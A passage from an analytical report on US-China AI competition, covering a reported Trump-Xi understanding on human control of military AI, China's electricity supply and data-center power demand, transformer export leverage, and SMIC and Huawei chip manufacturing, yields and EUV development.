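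The promise covers only the decision to launch and doesn't mention the warning systems and analysis a president would use to make it. An AI could mistakenly report incoming missiles and do enormous harm without either country breaking the promise. The two leaders also wanted military AI to develop in "a prudent and responsible manner", but they did not define this, and it was unclear whether further talks would follow.

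The understanding that Xi and Donald Trump reached in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, would go further, if it exists in the form Washington describes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced it on CNBC the next day, saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Bessent added that SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

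The first version would cover every military decision in which AI plays a part, down to a single drone's choice of target. The last would cover only the launch of a major operation, and the Russian drones that Li and Ji described would satisfy it because a person sent them. Bessent was speaking on television and may not have meant to draw this distinction.

China's record is much shorter. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more to guard against the risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The report does not mention military AI, and it presents the statement as Xi's own view, not as an agreement between the two leaders. Xi had said nearly the same at the White House in September, according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI*. On the American side, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human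 control of military SI* found no written statement from the talks that included the agreement.

Bessent could still be right despite Beijing's silence. Leaders often agree on things in conversation that neither side writes down, and Xi's general phrase could include weapons. But Beijing put a military promise in its own summary in 2024, so it could have done so again. A more recent case also gives reason for caution. After the September summit in Washington, the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Asked about this, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China respected the American wording. Xinhua's record of the Shenzhen meeting used "artificial intelligence".

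Bessent's account is most likely an American interpretation of a friendly but general exchange. It is weak evidence that China has accepted a new limit on its weapons, though it is consistent with what *PLA Daily* has published for years.

### Can anyone check?

Skeptics have a strong argument that compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but nobody outside a military can see whether a person considered a particular strike before approving it or simply clicked through a list. A programmer could remove the approval step without visibly changing the weapon. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, which operations count as major, or how much human involvement is enough. Beijing has no better way of checking American systems.

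Pressure to decide faster may be the bigger threat to the promise. In April 2026 a *PLA Daily* commentator called the American and Israeli campaign against Iran a "turning point" for AI in war, because AI had supported every stage of operations for the first time, from intelligence to assessing the results. The commentator urged the PLA to adopt AI faster, Liu reported. That spring Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) recorded a rise in Chinese military commentary on America's wartime use of AI. If each side believes the other decides faster, both have a reason to shorten or skip human review.

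Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make. Liao expects deadly mistakes to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

The promise could still hold where leaders already want human control. Xi has good reason to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for himself, and China's official policy of never using them first means its forces should not need to launch within minutes. This could change if China keeps more of its nuclear weapons ready to fire, as the Pentagon expects by 2030, because its leaders might then feel pressure to decide before incoming missiles land. Human control will probably erode sooner in missile defense, electronic warfare and drone combat, where seconds matter and each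 decision seems less important.

In September the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications and to set up a channel for AI incidents. These might help one side explain that a machine had made a mistake before the other side retaliated, though neither would reveal a broken promise. Such explanations would be especially useful if the PLA adopts AI-enabled command, since Nouwens expects the risk of escalation to rise when outsiders cannot tell how the PLA makes decisions. Nouwens suggests watching the progress of civilian decision-making software in China, which could indicate how close the military is to an equivalent.

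## China's electricity supply and the power needs of data centers

A shortage of electricity is unlikely to stop China from pursuing its AI goals this decade. China generates more than twice as much power as the United States, transmits it over longer distances and connects new data centers to the grid faster. But several of the most quoted figures exaggerate this lead, and Chinese companies are limited more by chips than by power. American companies have better chips but often wait years for power, though analysts disagree about how much these waits slow them.

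### Generation and capacity

China generated 10,583 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and the United States generated 4,520, according to Our World in Data figures in Townhall's *China Is Outbuilding America's AI Future* (2026). In 1985 China generated less than a sixth as much as the United States. The United States still has more electricity per person, about 13,000 kilowatt-hours a year compared with 7,500 in China.

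The gap in total output will probably widen. In *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) forecasts that demand will rise by about 2,600 TWh in China and 420 TWh in the United States between 2025 and 2030. China would add more demand each year than the United States adds in all five. Ge Ju of China's National Energy Administration (NEA) expects even faster growth of about 600 TWh a year, according to Science and Technology Daily. Growth in 2026 has so far been slower than either forecast. Consumption from January to October rose 3.7% to 8,944 TWh, according to the NEA's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026), and at that pace the full-year increase would be under 400 TWh.

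Headlines usually compare generating capacity, which makes China's lead look larger. China added 543 GW in 2025, and since 2021 it has added more than the United States has in its history, according to Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story. The United States added an estimated 64 GW last year, according to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc bùng nổ năng lượng nhằm san lấp khoảng cách AI*, which cites Nikkei Asia.

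These are nameplate figures, meaning the most that the plants can produce. A plant's capacity factor is the share of that maximum it produces on average over a year, so:

yearly output in TWh = capacity in GW × 8.76 × capacity factor

Solar panels in China have a capacity factor of about 13%, because they produce nothing at night and little under cloud. Wind turbines reach about 23%. Chinese coal plants averaged roughly 46% in the first half of 2026, judging by China Electricity Council figures in Sxcoal's *China 2026 H2 power demand to rise 5-6% YoY* (2026). Coal plants could run much more, but grid operators increasingly use them as backup. The table applies these rates to the plants China added in 2025, using the solar and wind figures from PVTIME's *315GW+119GW* (2026), and applies the coal rate to all other new plants.

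| Added in 2025 | Capacity | Capacity factor | Yearly output | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 GW | 13% | 359 TWh | 41 GW |
| Wind | 119 GW | 23% | 240 TWh | 27 GW |
| Coal, gas, hydro and nuclear | 109 GW | 46% | 439 TWh | 50 GW |
| All plants | 543 GW | 22% | 1,038 TWh | 118 GW |

Solar made up 58% of the new capacity but would provide only about a third of the new output. Across China's whole system, wind and solar accounted for 47.3% of capacity at the end of 2025 but 22% of the year's output, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). China has about three times the United States' capacity of roughly 1.3 terawatts but generates only 2.3 times as much electricity.

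Even so, the power plants China added in 2025 could produce almost a quarter as much electricity as all American plants do. The net gain is smaller, because some of the new plants' output replaces output from older ones. The average Chinese plant ran for the equivalent of 3,119 hours at full capacity in 2025, or 36% of the year, 312 hours fewer than in 2024, according to Xinhua's *Solar leads growth in China's power generation capacity* (2026).

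China's 2025 building rate also looks exceptional. Capacity reached 4.16 terawatts at the end of October 2026, according to Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026). That implies that China added about 270 GW in the first ten months of 2026, compared with about 400 GW in the same months of 2025. The government's power system plan for 2026 to 2030 projects 5.4 terawatts of capacity by 2030, which would mean adding about 300 GW a year. The research firm BloombergNEF expects China to add over 3.4 terawatts in five years, more than twice as much as the plan. Under either forecast, China would build far more than the United States.

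### Moving power across the country

China's best wind and sunshine and much of its coal are in the north and west, while most people and factories are in the east. To carry power between them, China has built ultra-high-voltage lines, which use either direct current at 800 kilovolts or more or alternating current at 1,000 kilovolts. At a higher voltage, a line needs less current to deliver the same power, and the heat it loses falls with the square of the current. Doubling the voltage therefore cuts these losses to a quarter. The lower losses make it practical to send power 2,000 kilometers.

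China had 43 of these lines by July 2026 and could move more than 380 GW between regions, according to Global Times' *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (2026). The newspaper gives American capacity between regions as 84.4 GW and calls this "roughly half" of China's, but by its own figures it is less than a quarter. The two totals may cover different kinds of line. The amount of electricity carried is a better guide to how much the lines are used. In 2025 they carried 998 TWh between regions, almost a tenth of national consumption, according to a Chinese television report by Ding, Sun and Yang (2026), *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%*. That averages 114 GW, so much of the capacity is unused for much of the year.

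Global Times exaggerates the difference between the two countries' grids when it calls China's "nationally unified" and contrasts it with an American system split into three largely separate parts. China's power system plan keeps regional grids that run separately and exchange power through special links. Provinces could send each other only 80 GW of emergency power in 2025, which planners want to raise to 120 GW by 2030. China's larger advantage is that its state companies routinely plan and build lines across provincial borders. The IEA estimates that a new transmission line in an advanced economy takes four to eight years, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (2026).

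### Connection and price

David Fishman, an electricity specialist at the Lantau Group in Shanghai, told Bloomberg that connecting a new data center to the grid is "a non-issue in China". Some American utilities tell data center developers to expect to wait years for a connection. Construction is also faster in China, where a typical data center takes 12 to 18 months to build, compared with 18 to 24 months in the United States, according to *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting in the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság.

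A common claim is that Chinese data centers pay less than half the American price for power. VietTimes, citing Nikkei Asia, puts the Chinese price at about 3 US cents per kilowatt-hour, a third of the American price, which implies an American price of about 9 cents. The prices in Világgazdaság are higher and vary widely, as shown in the table, which converts them at 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

| Place | Yuan per kilowatt-hour | US cents | Compared with 9 cents |
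|---|---|---|---|
| Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | 0.358 | 5.3 | 41% cheaper |
| Many large Chinese cities | over 0.60 | over 9 | about the same or dearer |
| Beijing | about 0.80 | about 12 | a third dearer |

Electricity costs about 5.4 cents per kilowatt-hour even in Ulanqab, one of China's cheapest sites. Subsidies could explain the claimed price of 3 cents, since some data centers that run Chinese AI processors reportedly pay up to 50% less, which would lower Ulanqab's price to 2.7 cents. The claim may therefore be right for a few subsidized sites in the north and west, but it is wrong for China as a whole.

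Cheap power saves little compared with the price of AI chips. Global Times estimates that 10,000 AI chips in Zhongwei, a city in Ningxia where power costs 0.36 yuan a kilowatt-hour, would save about 16.4 million yuan a year compared with eastern China. That is about $245 a chip a year, and leading AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Electricity makes up 60% to 70% of a data center's running costs, according to an estimate that the ratings agency Dagong Credit attributes to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, but this presumably leaves out the cost of buying the chips.

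### How much power data centers will need

Chinese computing centers used 170 TWh in 2025, or 1.6% of the country's electricity, according to *去年全国算力中心总用电量1700亿千瓦时* (Liao, 2026). That is an average draw of about 19 GW. Wang Hongzhi, the head of the National Energy Administration, expects their use to reach about 800 TWh by 2030, which would be about 6% of the country's total, though other forecasts are much lower.

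| Forecast for 2030 | Yearly use | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* | 289 TWh | 33 GW |
| A middle figure, of unclear origin | 479 TWh | 55 GW |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, assuming explosive AI growth | over 700 TWh | over 80 GW |
| NEA | about 800 TWh | about 91 GW |

Recent growth fits the higher forecasts better. Growing from 170 to 800 TWh in five years would take 36% a year, while reaching 289 TWh would take only 11%. Electricity use in the NEA's category for internet data services, which seems to cover only some data centers, was 40.8% higher from January to October than a year earlier. Growth that fast is hard to sustain, and if chips remain scarce, Chinese companies may not be able to install enough of them to use 800 TWh.

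Even 91 GW is less than the 118 GW that the plants added in 2025 could supply on average. On the NEA's figures, data centers would account for about a fifth of the growth in Chinese electricity demand. They will account for about half of the growth in US demand, according to the IEA. BloombergNEF's figures are lower for both countries, at 6% for China and 38% for the United States. American planners have a harder job because data centers are pushing up demand that had hardly grown for nearly two decades.

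Forecasts for the United States vary as widely as those for China. The US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that American data centers used 192 TWh in 2024 and could use 649 TWh in 2030, or 74 GW on average, according to Global Times. The IEA's forecast implies an increase of about 210 TWh between 2025 and 2030, less than half the increase the laboratory projects from 2024 to 2030.

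### How much power China has to spare

A power system's reserve margin is the amount by which its capacity exceeds its expected peak demand. Fishman's statement that China's margin had never dipped below 80% to 100% is one of the most repeated claims about Chinese electricity. Fortune published it in August 2025 in *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025), which gave 15% as a typical American margin.

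Fortune did not explain how Fishman arrived at the range, but he seems to have compared nameplate capacity with peak demand. On that basis the margin is now even larger, at about 160%. Capacity was 4,040 GW in June, and demand peaked at a record 1,557 GW this summer, according to ITHome's *国家发改委：预计今年供暖季全国最高用电负荷将达 15.2 亿千瓦左右*. But most of that margin is wind and solar, and solar plants produce nothing on a winter evening, when demand can be very high. Without wind and solar, China has about 2,120 GW of plants, 36% above the record peak. Some of those plants are always under repair, and hydropower output falls in dry seasons.

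By the government's own measure, China's spare capacity is far below 80%. The power system plan puts "supply adequacy" at below 1.1 in 2025 and sets a binding target of more than 1.1 for 2030. Ge explained that 1.1 means having 10% to spare at the moment of highest demand, so China had less than 10% in 2025. That figure may not be directly comparable with the 15% that American grids aim for.

The margin is not growing quickly either. The China Electricity Council expected more than 400 GW of new plants in 2026 to add only about 100 GW of "effective" capacity, which grid operators can rely on at the peak. It expected peak demand to grow by about the same amount and predicted tight summer supply in some provinces of the southwest, center and east.

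Another popular figure comes from Goldman Sachs, which forecasts that China will have about 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030, three times what all the world's data centers are expected to need. Bloomberg reported the forecast in November 2025, and Energy Connects reprinted the story as *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US* (2025). If peak demand keeps growing by 90 to 100 GW a year, it will be around 1,950 GW in 2030, and the official minimum margin would be about 195 GW, half of Goldman's figure. Goldman's forecast could still prove right, because the official target is only a minimum. But data centers could not use all of the spare capacity, because a grid needs some for heat waves and breakdowns.

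China is short of power only on a few hot or cold evenings a year, when data centers need it along with everyone else. Outside these peaks, more than half of its coal capacity is typically unused, so it could easily generate more electricity over the year. The power shortages of 2021 and 2022 led to much of the recent construction of new capacity. China can support its data centers mainly because it builds capacity quickly, rather than because it has a huge unused reserve.

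### "East Data, West Computing"

In 2022 the government launched "East Data, West Computing", a program to put more data centers where power is cheap. It named eight national hubs. Four are in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, and the others are around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong's big cities, and Chengdu and Chongqing. Liao reported that electricity use by data centers in the hubs grew by about 39.5% a year over the past three years.

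Ulanqab, a formerly agricultural city, has 89 data centers open or planned, and companies have committed to about 15 GW there, according to Világgazdaság. Its cool climate reduces the cost of cooling, and Goldman estimates that construction costs about 20% less than in large cities. However, far less has been built than committed, and SemiAnalysis estimates that all of China's operating data centers have a combined capacity of about 24 GW.

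The programme's best-known fault is that many centers have stood partly idle. In 2024 the government set a target of using at least 60% of data center capacity nationwide by the end of 2025, which suggests that usage had been lower. Electricity use also suggests idle capacity, since data centers drew an average of 19 GW in 2025, including power for cooling, or about 60% of the 32 GW that Rystad Energy counted as installed. This is partly because local governments competed to build centers before they had customers or suitable chips. Usage may be improving, since Világgazdaság reports that the spread of AI agents is pushing up the price of renting chips in China and that analysts see little danger of overbuilding for now. But in July Goldman found that new centers were still slow to fill.

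Distance is a smaller problem for AI than for some other uses of data centers. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a message from Shanghai to Zhongwei, about 1,650 kilometers away, needs at least 17 thousandths of a second to get there and back. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer would not notice the delay. Factory control and financial trading need faster responses, so those systems tend to stay in the east. Training a model is well suited to the west because no users are waiting for a response, although companies still have to move large amounts of data there and find engineers willing to work in remote cities.

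The programme has also done less than planners hoped to use surplus wind and solar power. Grid operators turn wind and solar plants down when the lines are full or nobody needs the power. The government expects the grid to use only about 90% of potential wind and solar output over the next five years, and as little as 85% in some regions. At 2025 levels, wasting a tenth would amount to about 250 TWh a year, more than all of China's data centers used.

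Data centers can't easily absorb this surplus because it varies with the weather, while they need power day and night. Pei Shanpeng, a director at the State Power Investment Corporation, told a conference in Beijing that data centers "cannot really adjust power consumption load much" because their owners want to run expensive chips as hard as possible (Reuters, reposted on the blog Awesome Capital, 2026).

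In Zhongwei, the power company Datang has a 500-megawatt solar farm and plans a 1.5-gigawatt wind farm by the end of 2026, according to Global Neighbours' *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid*. Together they would have a nameplate capacity of 2 gigawatts, but at typical capacity factors they would average about 0.4 gigawatts. A data center that drew 0.4 gigawatts would use as much electricity in a year as both farms generate, and would still need batteries or coal power on calm nights.

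The government has responded by planning power and computing together. Its June 2026 energy plan was the first national energy plan to mention computing power, and officials have approved 105 projects in which wind or solar plants supply users directly, according to Dialogue Earth's *Computing power features in China's new-energy plan* (2026). Planners also want to more than double battery and similar storage to 300 GW by 2030. The official usage rate will not fully show whether joint planning works, because the power system plan excludes electricity wasted at some direct-supply projects from that rate.

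### Whether power limits the United States

The argument that power limits American AI rests mostly on delays. Samantha Gross of the Brookings Institution told Bloomberg that developers now talk about "time to power" because it determines how fast they can grow. In Bloomberg's *Goldman Sachs Warns US Grids Face Power Crunch by 2030* (2026), a Goldman analyst expects almost all American grids to lack critical spare capacity by the end of the decade. OpenAI has warned that an "electron gap" with China threatens American leadership in AI, but it wants faster permits for its own data centers and so has an interest in making the gap look alarming.

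Local opposition makes the delays worse. It blocked or delayed projects worth more than $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to research that Global Times cites. Townhall reports that some states have imposed moratoriums on data centers or required them to generate their own electricity. Democrats, who will control Congress from January, are preparing tougher rules to protect consumers from rising bills, according to The Straits Times.

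The backlog of grid connection requests is weak evidence that the United States will run short of power for data centers. Developers often file requests in several places for a project they will build only once, so the total is a poor measure of how much power they need. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects American grid operators to serve only about 28% of the more than 1,000 GW of requests from data centers, but that would still be about 280 GW, five times what American data centers have now (56 GW, according to SemiAnalysis).

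Companies can also avoid the queue by building their own power plants. Amazon has been developing a data center in Texas beside a private 7.65 GW gas plant that does not connect to the grid. Running at full output all year, the plant would produce 67 TWh, about two-fifths of what all of China's data centers used in 2025. Such plants need gas turbines and pipelines, and their electricity usually costs more than grid power.

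AI companies can afford to pay more for electricity because it is a small part of their costs. Suppose a chip and its share of the building cost $40,000 and last five years, or $8,000 a year. If the chip draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, its electricity costs about $1,100 a year at 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. Doubling the price of power would raise the total cost by about 12%. A company that expects the chip to earn much more than it costs would pay that increase to start a year earlier. Researchers at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, have called the American power bottleneck overblown for a similar reason.

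The record so far also supports the skeptics. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025, and American projects moved faster than those in most other countries. But it warned that grid capacity, permits and politics were becoming tighter limits. American data centers still have more than twice the capacity of Chinese ones.

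I think limited power is slowing the construction of American data centers but not yet threatening the American lead in AI. It delays individual projects and favors companies that can pay for their own power plants. Large numbers of finished chips waiting for electricity would be a clear sign that power had become the main limit. In January Elon Musk predicted that this could happen by the end of 2026 everywhere except China. China has enough electricity to power many more chips than it has, and to run less efficient ones, such as Huawei's.

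### Transformers as leverage

Transformers also give Beijing a possible way to put pressure on Washington. They raise the voltage of electricity for long-distance lines and lower it again for users, and every large data center needs them. Wen Yonggang of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore told The Straits Times that the United States does not make enough transformers and depends heavily on imports, including from China. The IEA says waiting times for critical grid components have doubled over the past three years.

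In a transformer shortage, losing even a modest supplier would lengthen the wait for everyone. If Beijing restricted exports, American utilities and data center developers would have to compete for transformers from other countries, such as South Korea and Mexico, and new data centers would open later and cost more.

A Chinese ban on transformer exports would give Beijing limited leverage over the United States. Transformers last for decades, so a ban would not shut down data centers already running, and American buyers would have time to find other suppliers or build factories. Chinese manufacturers would lose sales, and other countries would have a reason to stop relying on them. This leverage is weaker than Washington's hold over China through advanced chips, because several countries can make transformers but very few companies can make the best AI chips. A ban would be most useful to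 Beijing as an addition to its rare earth controls, at a time when American companies were already waiting for power.

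## Making AI processors in Chinese factories

China has the electricity to run far more AI chips than it can get, and making more of them at home is harder than building power plants. Its factories can produce AI processors, but with about half as many transistors per square millimeter as the best Taiwanese ones. This is mainly because China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and its own version has not yet made a chip. Even so, factory output is probably not limiting Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, this year.

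### Printing circuits without EUV

A chip factory makes many identical dies on a silicon wafer 30 centimeters across. For each layer of the circuit, a lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating. The factory etches the pattern into the wafer, adds new material and starts on the next layer.

Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced chips use a wavelength of 193 nanometers. The best ones, called immersion machines, focus the light more sharply through a thin layer of water over the wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometers, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them.

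An immersion machine can print features of the 28 nm generation in one exposure. For finer features, factories use multipatterning. They can print and etch every second line, then shift the pattern slightly and print the lines in between. They can also print once and multiply the lines with thin films. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) worked out how SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, uses the second method for Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* SMIC prints lines 128 nanometers apart, coats their sides with a film and removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls in place of each line. Repeating the process gives four walls for each original line, 32 nanometers apart, which set the positions of the transistors.

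Multipatterning slows production because each wafer passes through the same machines more often. A hypothetical machine that makes 200,000 exposures a month can handle 10,000 wafers that need 20 exposures each, but only 5,000 that need 40. The extra steps also lower the yield, the share of dies that work. Each new pattern has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometers, and a small error can join two wires or leave a gap.

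EUV machines can print the finest layers of a 7 nm or 5 nm chip in one exposure, which saves steps and avoids many of these errors. Chipmakers can make 7 nm chips without them. Taiwan's TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, began 7 nm production in 2018 with immersion DUV. DUV is much harder to use for chips more advanced than 7 nm. SMIC has been trying to make 5 nm chips but has not reached a workable yield, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

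### How far behind SMIC is

SMIC's most advanced process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, according to Epoch AI. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips, fits about 224 million. The ratio will probably stay near two to one, because Huawei is likely to move to SMIC's N+4 process, at about 137 million, in 2028, when Nvidia also expects to move to a denser TSMC process.

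With twice the transistor density, a designer can put about twice as many arithmetic units on a die of the same size. Newer processes also let chips do more work with the same power. Ahmad and Wagner found that Apple's low-power processor core was 20% faster at integer arithmetic than the best core in Huawei's Kirin 9030, while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. The gap comes partly from the manufacturing process and partly from Huawei's designs.

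SMIC has still made impressive progress since the controls began. N+3 matches the density of TSMC's N6, a process in the 7 nm family, without EUV. Its finest wires are 32.5 nanometers apart, compared with 36 nanometers in Intel's latest laptop chips. This doesn't show that SMIC has overtaken Intel, as some headlines suggested, because wire spacing is only one of several dimensions that determine density. N+3 also costs more to run than N6, and TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to analyze them, expects the tight wiring to cause "significant yield challenges", according to Tom's Hardware.

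### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

Engineers often estimate yield with a simple formula:

yield = e^(−area × defect density)

A die's area times the defect density gives the average number of defects per die. If defects fall at random and any one ruins a die, the formula gives the share of dies that have none. SMIC does not publish its defect density, so the table assumes 0.2 defects per square centimeter. The table compares the two die sizes that Epoch AI reports for Huawei's Ascend AI processors. Each processor contains two dies.

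| | Ascend 910C (2025) | Ascend 950 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Average defects per die | 1.33 | 0.8 |
| Yield | 26% | 45% |
| Dies that fit on a wafer | about 80 | about 143 |
| Working dies per wafer | about 21 | about 64 |
| Working silicon per wafer | about 140 cm² | about 257 cm² |

With the smaller dies, Huawei gets about 1.8 times as much working silicon from each wafer, and three times as many chips because each chip also contains less silicon. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies for this reason. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, which had made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei in violation of export controls. The 950 depends much more on SMIC.

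The yield penalty for larger dies would be small in a factory with few defects. At 0.05 defects per square centimeter, the yields would be 72% and 82%, and Huawei would have little reason to shrink its dies. SMIC's defect density could also be higher than 0.2. Epoch AI assumes in one example that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone dies work, which implies a density of about 0.26. At that density, the yields in the table would fall to about 18% and 35%.

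Real yields can be higher than the formula predicts, because designers often include spare cores and switch off the faulty ones. Yields can also be lower, because alignment errors from multipatterning can ruin many dies at once. Building an equally powerful chip from smaller dies takes more of them and more difficult packaging. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) still describes small dies with advanced packaging as a realistic way for Chinese companies to reach reasonable yields and large volumes.

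### Whether factories limit output

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) argued in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, published by SemiAnalysis, that SMIC would soon stop being the bottleneck for Ascend chips. They estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. They thought the main limit was high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that most AI chips need.

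A rough calculation supports them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. At the table's 32 chips per wafer, that takes about 33,000 wafers, or just over two weeks of SMIC's estimated capacity. Even if only a tenth of the dies worked, Huawei would need about 150,000 wafers, or two and a half months of capacity.

The opposing view is that SMIC's advanced lines are already too small to meet demand. According to Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, the capacity shortage is a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than chip design. SMIC's customers include Cambricon, whose AI chips are popular with ByteDance, and Huawei's phone business. Huawei has shipped more than 100 million devices with Kirin chips since August 2023, or about 2.6 million a month. With a die of about 140 mm² and the same defect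 density, these chips would take nearly 8,000 wafers a month, almost three times as many as the Ascend 950s.

Phones and Ascends together would therefore use less than a fifth of SMIC's estimated capacity. If the lines are full, either other customers take most of the wafers, yields are far below those in the table, or SMIC's capacity is smaller than SemiAnalysis thought. Nobody outside SMIC and its customers seems to know which. SMIC ran at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, but that figure covers all its factories, including those making older chips (The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*). Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said many people expect a severe capacity shortage across the chip industry in 2027 that could last until mid-2028 or later (Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

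The two sides are partly describing different companies. SMIC has strong reasons to serve Huawei first, so Huawei can get enough wafers, while a smaller designer may wait for months. Huawei could also shift wafers from phones to AI, as Patel and colleagues suggested. China would not run out of phones, since Oppo and Xiaomi have their phone chips made at TSMC. So far Huawei has kept making phone chips, presumably because small dies yield better and sell well.

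Wafers could become Huawei's main limit later. About half of its Ascend chips this year use ordinary memory that is easier to get than HBM, and Chinese HBM production is growing. Epoch AI notes that if Huawei pairs more computing power with each gigabyte of memory, as Nvidia is doing, it will need more logic dies and could reach SMIC's production limits. Epoch AI assumes it takes five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing the chip that uses it, so production lines that open at the end of one year add little to output until the middle of the next.

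### Huawei's own factories

Huawei is also building factories. According to SemiAnalysis, it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Patel and colleagues cited reports that factories they believe Huawei owns could together produce more than SMIC by 2026. There is little public evidence that this has happened, and Epoch AI still treats SMIC as the maker of Huawei's dies.

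SiCarrier, a toolmaker that grew out of Huawei, is meant to reduce these factories' need for foreign equipment. It showed about 30 machines for etching, coating, measuring and testing at a Shanghai trade fair in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). It is also the parent of Yuliangsheng, which makes lithography machines. If Huawei succeeds, it will control everything from the machines to the finished chip, which would help its engineers fix yield problems faster by adjusting the design, process and equipment together.

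### Stacking dies instead of shrinking transistors

Huawei's long-term answer to SMIC's low density is LogicFolding, which splits a circuit between two dies and bonds them face to face. This fits more transistors above each square millimeter of the package without making them smaller. Signals also travel shorter distances, which saves time and power. The Kirin 9050, the first chip to use the method, is in mass production, and Huawei says its density is 53.5% higher, according to Global Times' *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*. Huawei wants to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031.

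This comparison overstates the method's benefits. A folded chip needs as much printed silicon as two ordinary dies, so folding doesn't increase SMIC's wafer output and may use more wafers. Yield is also lower, because a factory that bonds whole wafers cannot choose which dies are paired, and a good die can end up on a bad one. In Epoch AI's example, where 70% of phone dies work, about half of the two-die stacks do. With 800 mm² dies, about 1% of the stacks work. Large AI chips also produce hundreds of watts of heat, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip, and stacked dies are harder to cool.

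Huawei therefore plans to practice on phones first and use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip only in 2030. Nvidia expects to stack logic dies in 2028, on a process about twice as dense. Still, the method suits China because it has a strong packaging industry and US controls do not cover most of the machines for joining two layers. The controls do cover some of the equipment for stacking three or more layers, and Huawei will probably need that many to reach its 2031 target.

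### China's attempt to build EUV machines

People involved in China's EUV program compare it to the Manhattan Project. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a government team in Shenzhen finished a prototype in early 2025 with the help of former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names. Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers at companies and institutes around the country. Outsiders have not found a similarly secret, centrally directed Chinese effort to build AGI, which supports the view that Beijing puts independence from foreign technology first.

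The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had made no working chips by the time of the report. Tom's Hardware still listed none in August 2026. Its optics are the weakest part, because the team has struggled to obtain mirrors as precise as those Zeiss of Germany makes for ASML. Light sources are also a problem, since ASML's production machines deliver about 600 watts, while a group at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100.

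In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, displayed a prototype EUV light source rated at 15 watts. The company seems to measure power where the light originates, whereas ASML measures it after the mirrors, where much of the light is lost (Tom's Hardware, *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*). Langdao's staff said that even a low-power version was three to five years from mass production (UDN, *陸產EUV光源樣機現身了 朗道燧岩展出高端曝光機心臟*). Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed the same month that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date (*Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф*, 2026).

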